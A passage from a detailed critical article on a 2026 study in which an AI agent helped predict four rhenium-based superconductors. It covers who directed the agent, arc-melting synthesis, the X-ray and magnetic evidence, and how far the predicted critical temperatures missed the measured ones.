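The published dialogue supports the more careful description, because in all five requests the user decided what to do next and the agent worked out how. This is clearest in the request for filters, where the user specified each filter, including the stability limits, and the agent applied them. The user also chose the elements to keep and the ranking that put Hf21Re25 at the top.

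The second request left more to the agent. The user asked for promising systems without naming an element, and the agent decided how to describe the materials, which part of the map to examine and what to count. The agent suggested zirconium on its own. The user could have ignored the suggestion but built the next question around it.

This dialogue covers only one of the team's four stages of work. For each of the others, the paper shows a representative exchange, and the team notes that the actual process involved many more turns. It is therefore hard to tell how often the users rejected a suggestion, rephrased a request or started again. Only a complete record could rule out that they steered the agent towards compounds they already had in mind.

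That possibility deserves some attention because the experimenters knew this chemistry well. Shifeng Jin had studied ZrRe2 and had built the kagome database with colleagues including Lihong Wang, who made the samples. The database supplied Zr2VRe3, which led the search towards vanadium, and the rule about preserving the rhenium layers reflects the same expertise. However, none of the four announced compounds came directly from the kagome database. Hf21Re25 was in MPDS, and the agent's high score for it did not depend on anyone's interest in kagome lattices.

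The team also uses the term "self-evolution" for the creation of Elements-C from results in the literature. Here too, the users told the agent to train the new tool. The agent usefully gathered most of the training examples and ran the training, but it did not decide by itself that it needed a classifier, at least in the process the paper describes.

The agent clearly helped by considering far more material than the researchers could have by hand. It compared the literature on 1,524 materials with their exact crystal structures, scored millions of crystals, and generated structures for mixtures that had none. People set the goal and the limits, and made the final choice of samples.

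The agent probably made more difference for some compounds than for others. Replacing some of the zirconium in ZrRe2 with hafnium or scandium is a standard way to look for new superconductors, and this team would have been well placed to try it without an agent. Hf21Re25 is better evidence for the method's value, because its structure was one of tens of thousands already in a database and nothing about its awkward formula would have made it an obvious compound to test.

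## Who made the samples, and how?

Lihong Wang made and tested the samples under Shifeng Jin's supervision, according to the paper's statement of contributions. Wang is one of four authors listed as equal contributors, and the other three designed and trained the model and the agent. Jin is one of the five corresponding authors.

The paper gives the experimenters' address as "Institution of Physics, University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences", which seems to merge two separate bodies. Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper on the kagome database lists both experimenters first at the Institute of Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, then at two different schools of the university. The samples therefore most likely came from the institute, although press coverage credits the university.

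Wang and colleagues built the database by searching more than 150,000 inorganic compounds and 26,000 known superconductors, and found 129 superconductors with kagome lattices. Jin was also the corresponding author on *Intermediately coupled type-II superconductivity in a La-based kagome metal La3Al* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which described a kagome superconductor made of lanthanum and aluminium. Jin's preprint *Weakly Coupled Type-II Superconductivity in a Laves compound ZrRe2* also discusses HfRe2, so Jin already knew that both parent compounds were superconductors.

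The paper's authors thus confirmed the predictions in their own laboratory. 赵 likewise writes that the research team made and verified the four compounds. This is normal for a first report of a new superconductor, but readers of the July announcement could easily have taken "confirmed" to mean an outside check. The paper doesn't describe one. Another group could repeat the work fairly easily, since it takes a few grams of metal and equipment that many materials laboratories own.

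### Melting metals with an electric arc

The team made eight compositions using the same steps: the four announced compounds, plus HfZr3Re8, Hf3ZrRe8, Zr2VRe3 and, as a control, HfZrRe. Wang first weighed powders of the pure metals in a glove box filled with argon, because fine zirconium and hafnium powders take up oxygen from the air and can catch fire. Li and colleagues give a purity of 99.99 percent for the hafnium, zirconium, rhenium and vanadium. They don't list scandium, presumably by oversight, since Zr3ScRe8 contains it.

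Wang then pressed the mixed powders into 3 g pellets at 2 tonnes per square centimetre, roughly 2,000 times atmospheric pressure. A pellet for Zr3ScRe8 contains about 2.47 g of rhenium, 0.45 g of zirconium and 0.075 g of scandium.

Wang melted each pellet with an electric arc on a water-cooled copper plate, called a hearth, in a chamber of argon. In an electric arc, as in welding, a large current flows through hot gas from an electrode to the metal. *Closed-loop machine learning for discovery of novel superconductors* (2022) reports currents of about 50 to 100 amperes for a different set of compounds.

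The method suits these compounds because of rhenium, which has the highest melting point of any metal except tungsten:

| Metal | Melting point | Boiling point |
|---|---|---|
| Rhenium | 3,186 °C | about 5,600 °C |
| Hafnium | 2,233 °C | about 4,600 °C |
| Vanadium | 1,910 °C | about 3,400 °C |
| Zirconium | 1,855 °C | about 4,400 °C |
| Scandium | 1,541 °C | about 2,800 °C |

An ordinary furnace can't reach such temperatures, and finding a suitable container is also difficult. Chemists often seal samples in quartz tubes, but ElementsClaw's feasibility rules for synthesis allow these only up to 1,200 °C. Ceramic crucibles withstand more heat, but molten zirconium and hafnium pull oxygen out of most of them. The hearth's copper melts at only 1,085 °C, but the water carries heat away so fast that the sample metal touching the hearth stays solid. The melt sits in this thin shell of its own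 material and picks up almost nothing from the hearth.

The underside of the pellet never gets as hot as the top. Rhenium is also more than three times as dense as zirconium and melts last, so it tends to collect at the bottom. Wang therefore flipped and remelted each ingot at least eight times. *Superconductivity of Ta-Hf and Ta-Zr alloys* (2023) reports four melts for alloys of tantalum with hafnium or zirconium.

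Arc melting works badly for metals that evaporate easily. *Closed-loop machine learning for discovery of novel superconductors* rules it out for magnesium and calcium compounds, and describes wrapping other volatile ingredients in foil made of the less volatile ones. Scandium is less volatile, but it boils below rhenium's melting point. Rhenium can dissolve in liquid zirconium well below that temperature, so the whole pellet need not get that hot, although the spot under the arc probably does.

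Li and colleagues used the exact ratio for Zr3ScRe8, with no extra scandium to make up for losses. In the tantalum study, weighing the ingot afterwards showed a negligible loss, but Li and colleagues don't mention weighing theirs. A large loss would have left too much rhenium for the Laves ratio, and the surplus would probably have formed a second, rhenium-rich compound. The X-ray pattern showed nearly a single phase, so any loss was probably small.

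Li and colleagues also do not describe any annealing, which means holding an ingot below its melting point for days or weeks so that its atoms can settle into lower-energy positions. An ingot on a cold hearth solidifies quickly, which tends to preserve the liquid's disorder.

The team used powder from the ingots for the X-ray and magnetic tests, and cut and polished thin slices of solid metal for the resistance tests. The tests thus examined different pieces, which is a problem if an ingot is uneven. *Closed-loop machine learning for discovery of novel superconductors* describes arc-melted samples of zirconium, nickel and indium in which the strength of the superconducting signal varied within a sample and between nominally identical samples. Some of the strongly superconducting samples contained gold-coloured flecks, and the only plausible phase of that colour was zirconium nitride, which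 superconducts below about 10 K.

Making a second batch is one protection against this. Mandal and colleagues, who also arc-melted their ZrRe2, used two batches and found that they had the same properties. Li and colleagues don't mention repeat batches.

### The difficulty with Hf21Re25

For seven of the eight compositions, the team loaded the furnace with elements in the exact ratio of the formula. They didn't do this for Hf21Re25 because HfRe2 formed alongside it at that ratio. HfRe2 superconducts at a higher temperature than the 2.5 K the team eventually reported for Hf21Re25, so its signal would have interfered with the measurement.

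HfRe2 contains proportionally more rhenium than Hf21Re25, so adding hafnium should make HfRe2 less likely to form. The team tried five starting ratios of hafnium to rhenium, from 1:1 to 1.4:1, and found that 1.2:1 gave the purest product. X-ray diffraction showed that this product was mostly Hf21Re25, with a trace of hafnium metal.

Li and colleagues argue that this hafnium cannot be the source of the superconducting signal, because hafnium becomes a superconductor only at 0.12 K and the sample's transition appeared at about 2.5 K. Leftover HfRe2 is not a likely source either, since its transition should appear at a higher temperature.

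The argument is sound for pure hafnium, but hafnium that solidifies from a melt containing rhenium may keep some of it dissolved, and alloying can change a metal's critical temperature considerably. This would matter little if the whole sample gave a strong magnetic signal, but the signal from Hf21Re25 was weak.

The reported ratios are also hard to reconcile with such a pure product. The formula needs only 0.84 hafnium atoms for each rhenium atom, so all five mixtures had far too much hafnium. If all the rhenium went into Hf21Re25, simple arithmetic gives the amount of hafnium left over:

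| Starting ratio, hafnium to rhenium | Hafnium beyond what the formula needs | Leftover hafnium as a share of the sample's mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 19% | 8% |
| 1.1:1 | 31% | 12% |
| 1.2:1 | 43% | 16% |
| 1.3:1 | 55% | 20% |
| 1.4:1 | 67% | 23% |

At the chosen ratio, nearly half a gram of hafnium should have been left over in a 3 g pellet, yet the team reports a purity above 95 percent. Hafnium boils at about 4,600 °C, so that much is unlikely to have evaporated. The surplus may have gathered in a part of the ingot that the team didn't grind up for the X-ray test, or the compound may be able to hold more hafnium than its formula shows.

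Alternatively, the paper may have reversed the ratio. A ratio of 1.2 rhenium atoms to one hafnium atom almost exactly matches the formula's 25 to 21, and the five mixtures would then fall on either side of it. But this would contradict the statement that the exact ratio failed.

A direct measurement of the composition would help settle the matter. The usual method is to fire an electron microscope's beam at a small spot on the sample, which makes the atoms there emit X-rays at energies characteristic of each element. *Strongly correlated electronic superconductivity in the noncentrosymmetric Re-Os-based high/medium-entropy alloys* (2025) describes this method for arc-melted alloys that also contain rhenium and hafnium. Li and colleagues report only diffraction, which identifies crystal structures but doesn't directly measure how much of each element is present.

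### What the X-ray patterns establish

The usual measure of the mismatch between model and data in a Rietveld refinement is the weighted profile residual:

$$R_{wp} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i^{\text{obs}} - y_i^{\text{calc}})^2}{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i^{\text{obs}})^2}}$$

Here *y*ᵢ is the X-ray intensity, observed or calculated, at the *i*-th angle, and the weight *w*ᵢ is larger for points with less noise. A perfect fit would give zero. Li and colleagues report about 6 percent for Hf21Re25 and about 5 percent for Zr4VRe7, which are good values for an ordinary laboratory instrument. They describe Zr3ScRe8 and the three hafnium–zirconium compounds as nearly single-phase and closely matching the predicted structures.

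The residual covers the whole pattern, including the smooth background between the peaks, so a strong background can make a mediocre fit look better. A residual of 5 percent therefore doesn't mean that 5 percent of the sample is something else. Purity is a separate estimate, based on the relative strength of each phase's peaks. The team puts it above 95 percent for Hf21Re25. That figure covers only crystalline material, because glassy or very disordered regions produce no sharp peaks.

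Still, the patterns are strong evidence that the main phase in each sample has the intended type of structure. If the samples are Laves phases, the good fits also suggest that P6/mmm is a labeling error, because a model with that symmetry would predict a different pattern.

Elements are easier to tell apart with X-rays when their atoms have very different numbers of electrons, because atoms scatter X-rays roughly in proportion to that number. Scandium has 21 electrons, vanadium 23, zirconium 40, hafnium 72 and rhenium 75. Li and colleagues conclude that the scandium in Zr3ScRe8 sits on zirconium sites and leaves the rhenium network intact. The data should support this well, because a scandium atom in place of rhenium would noticeably weaken the scattering from that site.

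Hafnium and rhenium, by contrast, scatter X-rays almost identically. If some of them had swapped places in HfZrRe4 or Hf21Re25, the patterns would hardly change. Chemistry makes many such swaps unlikely because the atoms differ in size, but the patterns don't confirm this. It is even harder to establish whether the elements that share a kind of site alternate regularly or mix at random.

### The HfZrRe control

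The agent had rejected HfZrRe as unstable. Under the same conditions as the other samples, HfZrRe separated into several phases instead of forming a single compound. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the framework can exclude unstable compositions.

The result fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence that the agent's predictions are reliable, because HfZrRe would probably have failed the test even if they were worthless. Metals melted together in an arbitrary ratio often separate into a mixture of simpler phases. HfZrRe also has only one rhenium atom for every two atoms of hafnium and zirconium, whereas a Laves phase such as HfRe2 has four. A chemist who knew that HfRe2 and ZrRe2 are stable might well have expected this mixture to separate.

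A harder test would have used a composition closer to the agent's limit of 0.05 eV per atom, or one that chemists expected to form but the agent rejected. Testing several of each would show how often the predictions are wrong. The control also tested only the predictions of stability. To test the predictions of superconductivity in the same way, the team would have had to make stable compounds that the agent had classified as non-superconductors, but none of the eight samples was such a compound.

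A compound that separates in an arc furnace may still be stable. When Wang first melted hafnium and rhenium in the exact ratio for Hf21Re25, the mixture also separated, and the team obtained the compound by trying other mixtures. Li and colleagues report no such attempts for HfZrRe, their control. By the standard they applied to it, Hf21Re25 would have counted as unstable after its first melt.

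## What do the measurements show for each compound?

Wang tested the samples in two ways: by their response to a magnetic field and by their electrical resistance. Li and colleagues report these temperatures for the four announced compounds:

| Compound | Magnetic response begins | Resistance starts to fall | Resistance reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zr3ScRe8 | 6.5 K | 6.8 K | 6.0 K |
| HfZrRe4 | 5.9 K | 6.7 K | 6.1 K |
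| Zr4VRe7 | 3.5 K | 5.1 K | no exact figure |
| Hf21Re25 | 2.5 K | 3.0 K | 2.0 K |

The other two mixtures of hafnium, zirconium and rhenium, HfZr3Re8 and Hf3ZrRe8, have magnetic onsets of 5.9 K and 5.7 K. The team gives no resistance figures for them.

*Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductors Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026), the retitled version of 29 April, replaces the resistance figures in the abstract with the magnetic ones, but the underlying data are the same. Both versions give both sets of temperatures for Zr3ScRe8 and HfZrRe4, and their tables of magnetic results are identical.

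The version with the higher figures in its abstract shows resistance curves for all four compounds. The 29 April version shows only the curves for Zr3ScRe8 and Hf21Re25. It gives the resistance results for HfZrRe4 in the text but omits the curve for Zr4VRe7, whose onset of 5.1 K is the hardest result in the table to explain.

Which compound has the highest critical temperature also depends on the measurement. Zr3ScRe8 leads by 0.6 K at the magnetic onset and by 0.1 K at the start of the resistance drop, while HfZrRe4 leads by 0.1 K at zero resistance. DAMO's figure of 6.5 K for the best of the four is fair, but these two compounds have practically the same critical temperature.

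### Why the two methods disagree

Li and colleagues attribute the lower magnetic temperatures to a connected superconducting path that forms before most of the sample becomes superconducting. On its own, this explanation would require resistance to reach zero at a higher temperature than the one at which the magnetic response begins. That happens only in HfZrRe4, where resistance reaches zero at 6.1 K and the magnetic response begins at 5.9 K. In Zr3ScRe8 and Hf21Re25, the magnetic response begins half a kelvin above the temperature of zero resistance.

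The two results are compatible because a magnetic signal doesn't need a continuous superconducting path. Screening currents can circulate inside a single grain, so scattered superconducting grains produce a signal even while the current between the contacts still has to cross ordinary metal. Cracks or poorer material between the grains can delay zero resistance further. Some of the difference may also come from using different pieces of each ingot for the two tests.

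Resistance falls to zero over a range of 0.8 K in Zr3ScRe8, 0.6 K in HfZrRe4 and 1.0 K in Hf21Re25. In a uniform crystal the range is usually a small fraction of a kelvin, and *Weakly Coupled Type-II Superconductivity in a Laves compound ZrRe2* reports a sharp transition above 6.1 K for the parent compound. The composition or the arrangement of the atoms probably varies within the new samples, which would be unsurprising in metal that solidified quickly on a cold hearth. A single critical temperature for any of them is therefore accurate to a few tenths of a kelvin at best.

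### How much of each sample superconducts

The team used AC susceptibility for the magnetic test. One coil applies a small oscillating magnetic field, and a second coil detects the sample's response. This measures screening, and the team describes no separate test of field expulsion.

The raw readings need correcting for the sample's shape. When a superconductor keeps a field out, the field lines bend around it and crowd together at its sides. The sample then has to screen a stronger field than the coil applies, so the reading can go well beyond −1, the value for complete screening. The demagnetising factor, N, describes the size of this effect, from 0 for an ideal needle lying along the field to 1 for an ideal thin disc facing it.

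The team packed its powders into cylindrical capsules and applied the field along the axis. For a cylinder of height H and diameter D, it used these two formulas:

$$N = \frac{1}{1 + 1.6\,(H/D)}, \qquad 4\pi\chi_{\text{true}} = \frac{4\pi\chi_{\text{obs}}}{1 - N\,(4\pi\chi_{\text{obs}})}$$

For a sample as tall as it is wide, the demagnetizing factor N is 1/2.6, or 0.385. Dividing an observed susceptibility of −0.73 by 1 + 0.385 × 0.73, or 1.28, gives a corrected value of −0.57. A perfect superconductor of the same shape would have an observed value of −1.63 and a corrected value of −1.

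These are the results for all six samples, from the supplement to Li and colleagues:

| Compound | Observed 4πχ | Corrected 4πχ | Shielding fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zr3ScRe8 | −1.49 | −0.92 | 92% |
| HfZrRe4 | −2.00 | −0.94 | 94% |
| HfZr3Re8 | −0.27 | −0.24 | 24% |
| Hf3ZrRe8 | −0.27 | −0.24 | 24% |
| Zr4VRe7 | −0.68 | −0.57 | 57% |
| Hf21Re25 | −0.033 | −0.03 | 3% |

The supplement doesn't list the samples' dimensions, but N can be calculated from the two columns of readings. It is about 0.42 for Zr3ScRe8, 0.56 for HfZrRe4 and 0.28 for Zr4VRe7, which implies that the packed powders were roughly 0.9, 0.5 and 1.6 times as tall as they were wide. Those shapes are reasonable for a small amount of powder in a capsule, so the corrections at least look consistent.

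The corrected values are still approximate. The formula for N comes from Prozorov and Kogan's *Effective Demagnetizing Factors of Diamagnetic Samples of Various Shapes* (2017), which calculates it for perfectly diamagnetic bodies, solid objects that screen the field completely except in a very thin surface layer, whereas a packed powder has gaps between its grains. If every grain screened the field on its own, like a small sphere with N = 1/3, the corrected value for Zr3ScRe8 would be −1.00 instead of −0.92. For HfZrRe4 it would be −1.20, which is impossible, so its grains must have acted at least partly as one body, unless the team underestimated the sample's volume.

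The shielding fractions above 90 percent could therefore easily be off by several percentage points. The correction matters much less for weak signals, so the shielding fraction of the Hf21Re25 sample was about 3 percent regardless of its shape.

### Zr3ScRe8 and HfZrRe4

The evidence that these two compounds superconduct is good. Both reach zero resistance and screen magnetic fields from more than 90% of their volume, and X-ray diffraction shows that each is nearly a single phase. A superconducting impurity could carry the current, but to screen that much of the volume it would have to make up most of the sample or form closed shells around the sample's grains. The diffraction patterns make it very unlikely that an impurity makes up most of either sample.

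The missing 6 to 8 percent may also be superconducting, because a magnetic field always enters the surface of a superconductor to a small depth. *Weakly Coupled Type-II Superconductivity in a Laves compound ZrRe2* gives critical fields for the parent compound that imply a depth of about a third of a micrometre. In a grain 20 micrometres across, a surface layer that thick is about a tenth of the volume. If the new compounds are similar, a fully superconducting powder could produce the values the team found.

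It is unclear from the transition temperature alone whether Zr3ScRe8 itself produces the signal, because ZrRe2 superconducts at nearly the same temperature. A sample in which much of the scandium had failed to enter the crystal might give similar curves. The claim that the superconductor contains scandium therefore depends on the X-ray refinement.

Two compounds with similar compositions, HfZr3Re8 and Hf3ZrRe8, give some extra support to the result for HfZrRe4. They came from separate ingots, and their magnetic onsets are within 0.2 K of that of HfZrRe4. Together the three samples are close to a repeat experiment, and the same accidental impurity is unlikely to have appeared in all of them.

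But their shielding fractions are only about a quarter of HfZrRe4's. This difference is surprising because all three compounds are mixtures of nearly identical metals with the same structure, similar purity and almost the same critical temperature. Li and colleagues do not discuss it.

The fine powder might explain it. With a penetration depth of a third of a micrometre, separate grains about 1.5 micrometres across would screen only 24 percent of their volume, even if every grain were fully superconducting. Different packing, an error in the estimated volume or a real difference in the material could also contribute. The two neighbours also have exactly the same observed and corrected values, which may be a coincidence, or someone may have copied one row into the other.

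This discrepancy casts little doubt on HfZrRe4, but it is a reason not to treat the shielding fraction as a precise measure of how much of a sample is superconducting. If the way the team prepared the powders lowered the values for the neighbours, it could also have lowered those for Zr4VRe7 and Hf21Re25.

### Zr4VRe7

Zr4VRe7 has a shielding fraction of 57 percent, which is too high for a trace impurity to explain, so most of the compound probably superconducts. In the main text, however, Li and colleagues report a shielding fraction of more than 70 percent at 2 K.

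The supplement's table doesn't support the higher figure for Zr4VRe7, "exceeding 70%". The uncorrected reading corresponds to 68 percent, and correcting for shape can only reduce it. The higher figure may come from an earlier analysis of the data. The corrected 57 percent is the figure to use, since the team shows how they calculated it. The main text and the supplement also give different figures for Zr2VRe3, the compound that failed, with about 0.3 percent in one and 1 percent in the other.

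A larger problem is that the resistance starts to fall at 5.1 K, 1.6 K above the magnetic onset. In the other three compounds, this gap is between 0.3 and 0.8 K. The caption to the curves describes the difference as slight and attributes it to a superconducting path forming early, but 1.6 K is nearly half of the compound's critical temperature.

Uneven mixing of the vanadium would explain why the resistance starts to drop above 3.5 K. Replacing 12.5 percent of the rhenium with vanadium lowers the critical temperature from about 6.1 K in ZrRe2 to 3.5 K. If the decline is steady, each percent of vanadium lowers it by about 0.2 K. Regions with only 5 percent vanadium would then superconduct at 5.1 K and start the drop in resistance. Regions with more than about 20 percent would still be ordinary metal at 2 K, which could also explain some of the missing shielding.

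X-ray diffraction might not reveal such unevenness, because vanadium and rhenium atoms are similar in size and the spacing of the crystal would change little from one region to the next. Measuring the composition at many points on a polished surface would be a better check. Until someone does that, 3.5 K is best taken as the temperature at which a large part of this sample becomes superconducting. A crystal with exactly one vanadium atom for every seven of rhenium might have a somewhat different transition temperature.

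A shielding fraction of 57 percent is better evidence about the bulk of the sample than zero resistance would be, so the missing figure for zero resistance matters less here than it would for a compound with a weak magnetic signal.

### Hf21Re25

The evidence that Hf21Re25 superconducts is much weaker. The ingot's resistance falls to zero at 2.0 K, so something in it superconducts. But the powder screens a magnetic field from only about 3 percent of its volume. The X-ray analysis puts the purity above 95 percent, so up to 5 percent could be other material. An impurity within that limit could produce the whole magnetic signal, and if it formed a connected network along the boundaries between grains, it could also carry a current without resistance.

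The team rejected Zr2VRe3 at about 1 percent, and 3 percent isn't clearly enough to justify a different conclusion. The signal could still come from leftover hafnium with some rhenium dissolved in it.

The paper is slightly inconsistent about Hf21Re25. The main text calls the superconductivity of Zr3ScRe8 and Zr4VRe7 "bulk", but says only that the magnetic data support superconductivity in Hf21Re25. The supplement presents the curves of all six samples as robust evidence for the onset of bulk superconductivity. The main text's weaker claim about Hf21Re25 fits the data better.

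The team could reasonably reply that the measurement may not have reached a low enough temperature. The paper calls the instrument a "DynaCool Magnetic Properties Measurement System", which seems to combine the names of two Quantum Design machines. In their standard form, both cool to about 1.8 K, which leaves a compound that starts to superconduct at 2.5 K only a narrow temperature range in which to develop its full response.

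This reply is weaker if the sample was uniform. In a uniform superconductor with a critical temperature of 2.5 K, the field would penetrate only about 30 percent deeper at 2 K than at the lowest temperatures, so nearly all of the screening should already be present unless the powder was extremely fine. Given ZrRe2's penetration depth, a signal of 3 percent would require grains only about half a micrometre across.

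The reply is much more plausible if the critical temperature varies from place to place in the compound. There is some reason to think it does, because the resistance drops between 3.0 K and 2.0 K, which is the widest of the three complete transitions and very wide for such a low critical temperature. Much of the compound might then become superconducting only below 2 K, where the team had little or no data.

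With such a low shielding fraction, Hf21Re25 could be a compound that is still becoming superconducting at 2 K or an ordinary metal with a few percent of superconducting impurity, and the published data can't distinguish between the two. Cooling the same powder to about 0.5 K, which many low-temperature laboratories can do with liquid helium-3, should settle the question fairly easily. If the shielding fraction rose to well over half, the team would be right, but if it stayed near 3 percent, an impurity would be the more likely explanation.

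The evidence is not strong enough to count Hf21Re25 as one of four confirmed superconductors. This is a problem for the announcement, because the agent's search seems to have mattered most for that compound.

### What the team did not report

Li and colleagues report no measurements of heat capacity or critical fields and made no single crystals. Papers on one new superconductor commonly include these, but a paper mainly about a search method could reasonably leave some of them for later. Heat capacity measurements would still have helped a great deal, especially for Hf21Re25.

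Heat capacity is the energy needed to warm a sample by one degree. Physicists gauge its jump at the critical temperature, Tc, by dividing it by γTc, where γ describes the electrons' heat capacity in the non-superconducting state. In the simplest version of the conventional theory, the result is 1.43 for a fully superconducting sample and proportionally less for a partial one, so a thin superconducting path or shell cannot produce a large jump.

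For ZrRe2, *Weakly Coupled Type-II Superconductivity in a Laves compound ZrRe2* gives a ratio of 1.24, which confirms bulk superconductivity. A sample of Hf21Re25 that was 3 percent superconducting would give about 0.04, which would be hard to detect. The low temperature does not prevent the measurement. In *RuAl6*, Ryżyńska, Chamorro and colleagues (2020) found a ratio of 1.58 in a compound of ruthenium and aluminium that superconducts only below 1.21 K, and used that ratio to confirm bulk superconductivity.

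Heat capacity would also help test the theory behind the search. Combined with the critical temperature, it gives an estimate of the coupling constant λ, which is 0.69 for ZrRe2. Comparing this estimate with Elements-T's predicted λ would show whether a correct critical temperature comes from a correct λ or from errors that cancel.

ZrRe2 has a lower critical field of 6.27 millitesla and an upper critical field of 12.77 tesla. Below the lower critical field, the material keeps the magnetic field out. Between the two, the field enters in thin threads called vortices, but the resistance can remain zero. Above the upper critical field, superconductivity disappears.

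The shielding fractions are less trustworthy if the magnetic test used a field above the samples' lower critical field, because vortices would have entered them and reduced the apparent screening. This is most likely near the critical temperature, where the lower critical field falls towards zero. Even if Hf21Re25 had the same lower critical field as ZrRe2 at the lowest temperatures, its value at 2 K would be about 2 millitesla. Instruments of this type often use weaker fields, but the paper's description of the measurement doesn't give the field strength.

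The upper critical field would be more interesting for physics. A magnetic field tends to align the spins of the two electrons in a pair, which breaks the pair apart. For a simple superconductor, this limits the upper critical field to about 1.86 tesla per kelvin of critical temperature (the Pauli limit), or 11.3 tesla for a compound with a critical temperature of 6.1 K. ZrRe2's upper critical field slightly exceeds this limit, and HfRe2's is also unusually high. The preprint on ZrRe2 describes this as a possible sign of unconventional behaviour. Measurements on Zr3ScRe8 and HfZrRe4 would show whether the upper critical field stays high when other metals replace some of the zirconium.

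Single crystals would mainly help with the structure. A powder pattern blends the reflections from grains pointing in every direction, whereas a single crystal gives each reflection separately. Separate reflections should settle the doubt about the space group and show more clearly where the vanadium sits in Zr4VRe7. With single crystals, physicists could also compare the critical fields along and across the kagome layers. The compounds' high melting points would make crystals hard to grow, so it is understandable that a first report doesn't include them.

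### Independent measurements

No other group appears to have published a synthesis or measurement of any of the four compounds since April 2026. That doesn't mean anyone has tried and failed, because researchers rarely do a second study soon after the first when a compound superconducts at only a few kelvin and resembles known ones.

*Multiband superconductivity in the kagome-lattice superconductor Re2Zr*, from June 2026, sets out to calculate the lattice vibrations of the parent compound, ZrRe2, and their coupling to electrons. It states that no such calculations had been reported for this compound before. Interest in ZrRe2 comes largely from earlier signs that weak magnetic fields arise inside it when it superconducts. Other groups might make samples with hafnium or scandium in place of some of the zirconium, because these could be useful for studying that effect.

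DAMO has made its database of predictions for all 2.4 million crystals free to researchers, according to 赵. The database gives other laboratories many candidates to test, but it can't replace a second set of measurements on the four compounds. HfZrRe4 would be the easiest to reproduce, since its elements mix readily in the exact ratio of the formula. To reproduce Hf21Re25, a laboratory would first have to find out which starting ratio of hafnium to rhenium works.

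## How well did the predictions match the laboratory results?

Elements-T, the tool that predicts critical temperatures, gave 6.91 K for Hf21Re25, and Wang measured 2.5 K. The prediction for Zr3ScRe8 was also too high, and Zr2VRe3, with the highest exact prediction of any compound the team made, showed no bulk superconductivity:

| Compound | Predicted critical temperature | Measured (magnetic onset) |
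|---|---|---|
| Zr3ScRe8 | above 9 K | 6.5 K |
| HfZrRe4 | above 4 K | 5.9 K |
| Zr4VRe7 | above 4 K | 3.5 K |
| Hf21Re25 | 6.91 K | 2.5 K |
| Zr2VRe3 | 11.07 K | no bulk superconductivity down to 2 K |

The 4 K for HfZrRe4 and Zr4VRe7 is the agent's general minimum for calling a material a likely superconductor. It is therefore unclear whether the prediction for HfZrRe4 was too high or too low, but the measured critical temperature of Zr4VRe7 was below 4 K. All the errors with a known direction are thus overestimates. Using the start of the resistance drop instead of the magnetic onset would improve the match only slightly. Hf21Re25 would then have a critical temperature of 3.0 K, and the prediction would still be 2.3 times too high.

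Simply guessing that every compound in the table had the same critical temperature as the parent compound, ZrRe2 (about 6.1 K), would have been more accurate than using Elements-T. The guess would have been off by 0.4 K for Zr3ScRe8 and 0.2 K for HfZrRe4. For Hf21Re25, it would have been 3.6 K too high, while the Elements-T prediction was 4.4 K too high. Such a guess only makes sense for close relatives of ZrRe2, whereas Elements-T gives a figure for any crystal.

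### What an average error of 1 K means

These misses seem inconsistent with the July announcement, in which DAMO put the average error in critical temperature at less than 1 K, according to 凤凰网科技. The paper's figure is 0.992 K, so the claim is accurate, but that figure measures how closely Elements-T reproduces other calculations and excludes any errors in those calculations. The team split its 1,227 calculated critical temperatures at random, trained the tool on 80 percent of them and checked it on the rest, about 245 materials.

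The tool did well on this test, with an R² (the share of the variation among materials that the predictions account for) of 0.816. Errors were somewhat larger for crystals with little symmetry, but that can't explain the misses here, since the compounds are hexagonal or rhombohedral. For Hf21Re25, the size of the repeating unit may matter more. It has 92 atoms, and quantum-mechanical calculations are so slow for large cells that the training data probably include few crystals like it.

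The team also tested its model against experiment by training a separate version on measured critical temperatures from SuperCon3D, in ten rounds that each held back a different tenth of the data for testing. The average error was 0.703 in the logarithm of the critical temperature, with an R² of 0.548.

The paper doesn't specify whether its logarithms are natural or base 10. An error of 0.703 is a factor of 2.0 if they are natural and 5.0 if they are base 10. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, this error and the R² together imply that the measured critical temperatures have a standard deviation of about 1.3 on the same logarithmic scale. With a middle value of 5 K, two thirds of the superconductors would then fall between 1.3 and 19 K for natural logarithms, or between 0.25 and 100 K for base 10. The narrower range is much more realistic, so the typical error is almost certainly a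 factor of two.

By the same reasoning, always guessing the middle value would give a typical error of about a factor of 2.8. Matformer, the best of the older models in the team's comparison, had an error of 0.755, or a factor of 2.1. Elements did slightly better than Matformer, but the difference was smaller than the variation in Elements' own results from round to round.

By this standard, the prediction for Zr3ScRe8, too high by a factor of at least 1.4, is not unusual. The prediction for Hf21Re25, off by a factor of 2.8, is worse than typical but not extreme. A prediction of 6 K in DAMO's database is best read as roughly 3 to 12 K, if the material superconducts at all.

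### How errors grow in the Allen–Dynes formula

Much of the difficulty lies in the physics. The training data come from calculations that use the formula of McMillan, Allen and Dynes, in which the critical temperature depends exponentially on the coupling constant λ. Differentiating the formula shows how an error in λ carries over:

$$\frac{\Delta T_c}{T_c} \approx \frac{1.04\,(1 + 0.38\,\mu^*)}{(\lambda - \mu^* - 0.62\,\mu^*\lambda)^2}\;\Delta\lambda$$

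With μ* = 0.1 and λ = 0.6, the fraction on the right is about 5, so an error of 0.01 in λ changes the critical temperature by 5 percent. At λ = 0.5, the same error changes it by 8 percent. Weakly coupled superconductors have the lowest critical temperatures, and these are therefore the hardest to predict in relative terms.

Elements-T also predicts λ, with an average error of 0.08 against the calculated values. For a hypothetical metal with a typical vibration frequency of 200 K and a true λ of 0.6, the formula gives a critical temperature of 4.6 K. An error of 0.08 in λ could lower that to 2.8 K or raise it to 6.5 K. The average error in the vibration frequency, about 24 K, matters less because the critical temperature is proportional to the frequency, so it would change the result for this metal by about 12 percent.

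The errors in transition temperature can be converted into errors in λ in the same way. If Hf21Re25 had a vibration frequency of 200 K, the predicted transition temperature of 6.91 K would correspond to a λ of 0.70, and the measured 2.5 K to a λ of 0.50. For Zr3ScRe8, the values would be at least 0.78 and about 0.68. The real frequencies are unknown, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the error in λ could be close to the tool's average for Zr3ScRe8 and more than twice that average for Hf21Re25.

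The repulsion parameter μ*, which the team set to 0.1 in its own calculation for Zr2VRe3, adds an error that more training on such data cannot remove.

### Why the errors go in one direction

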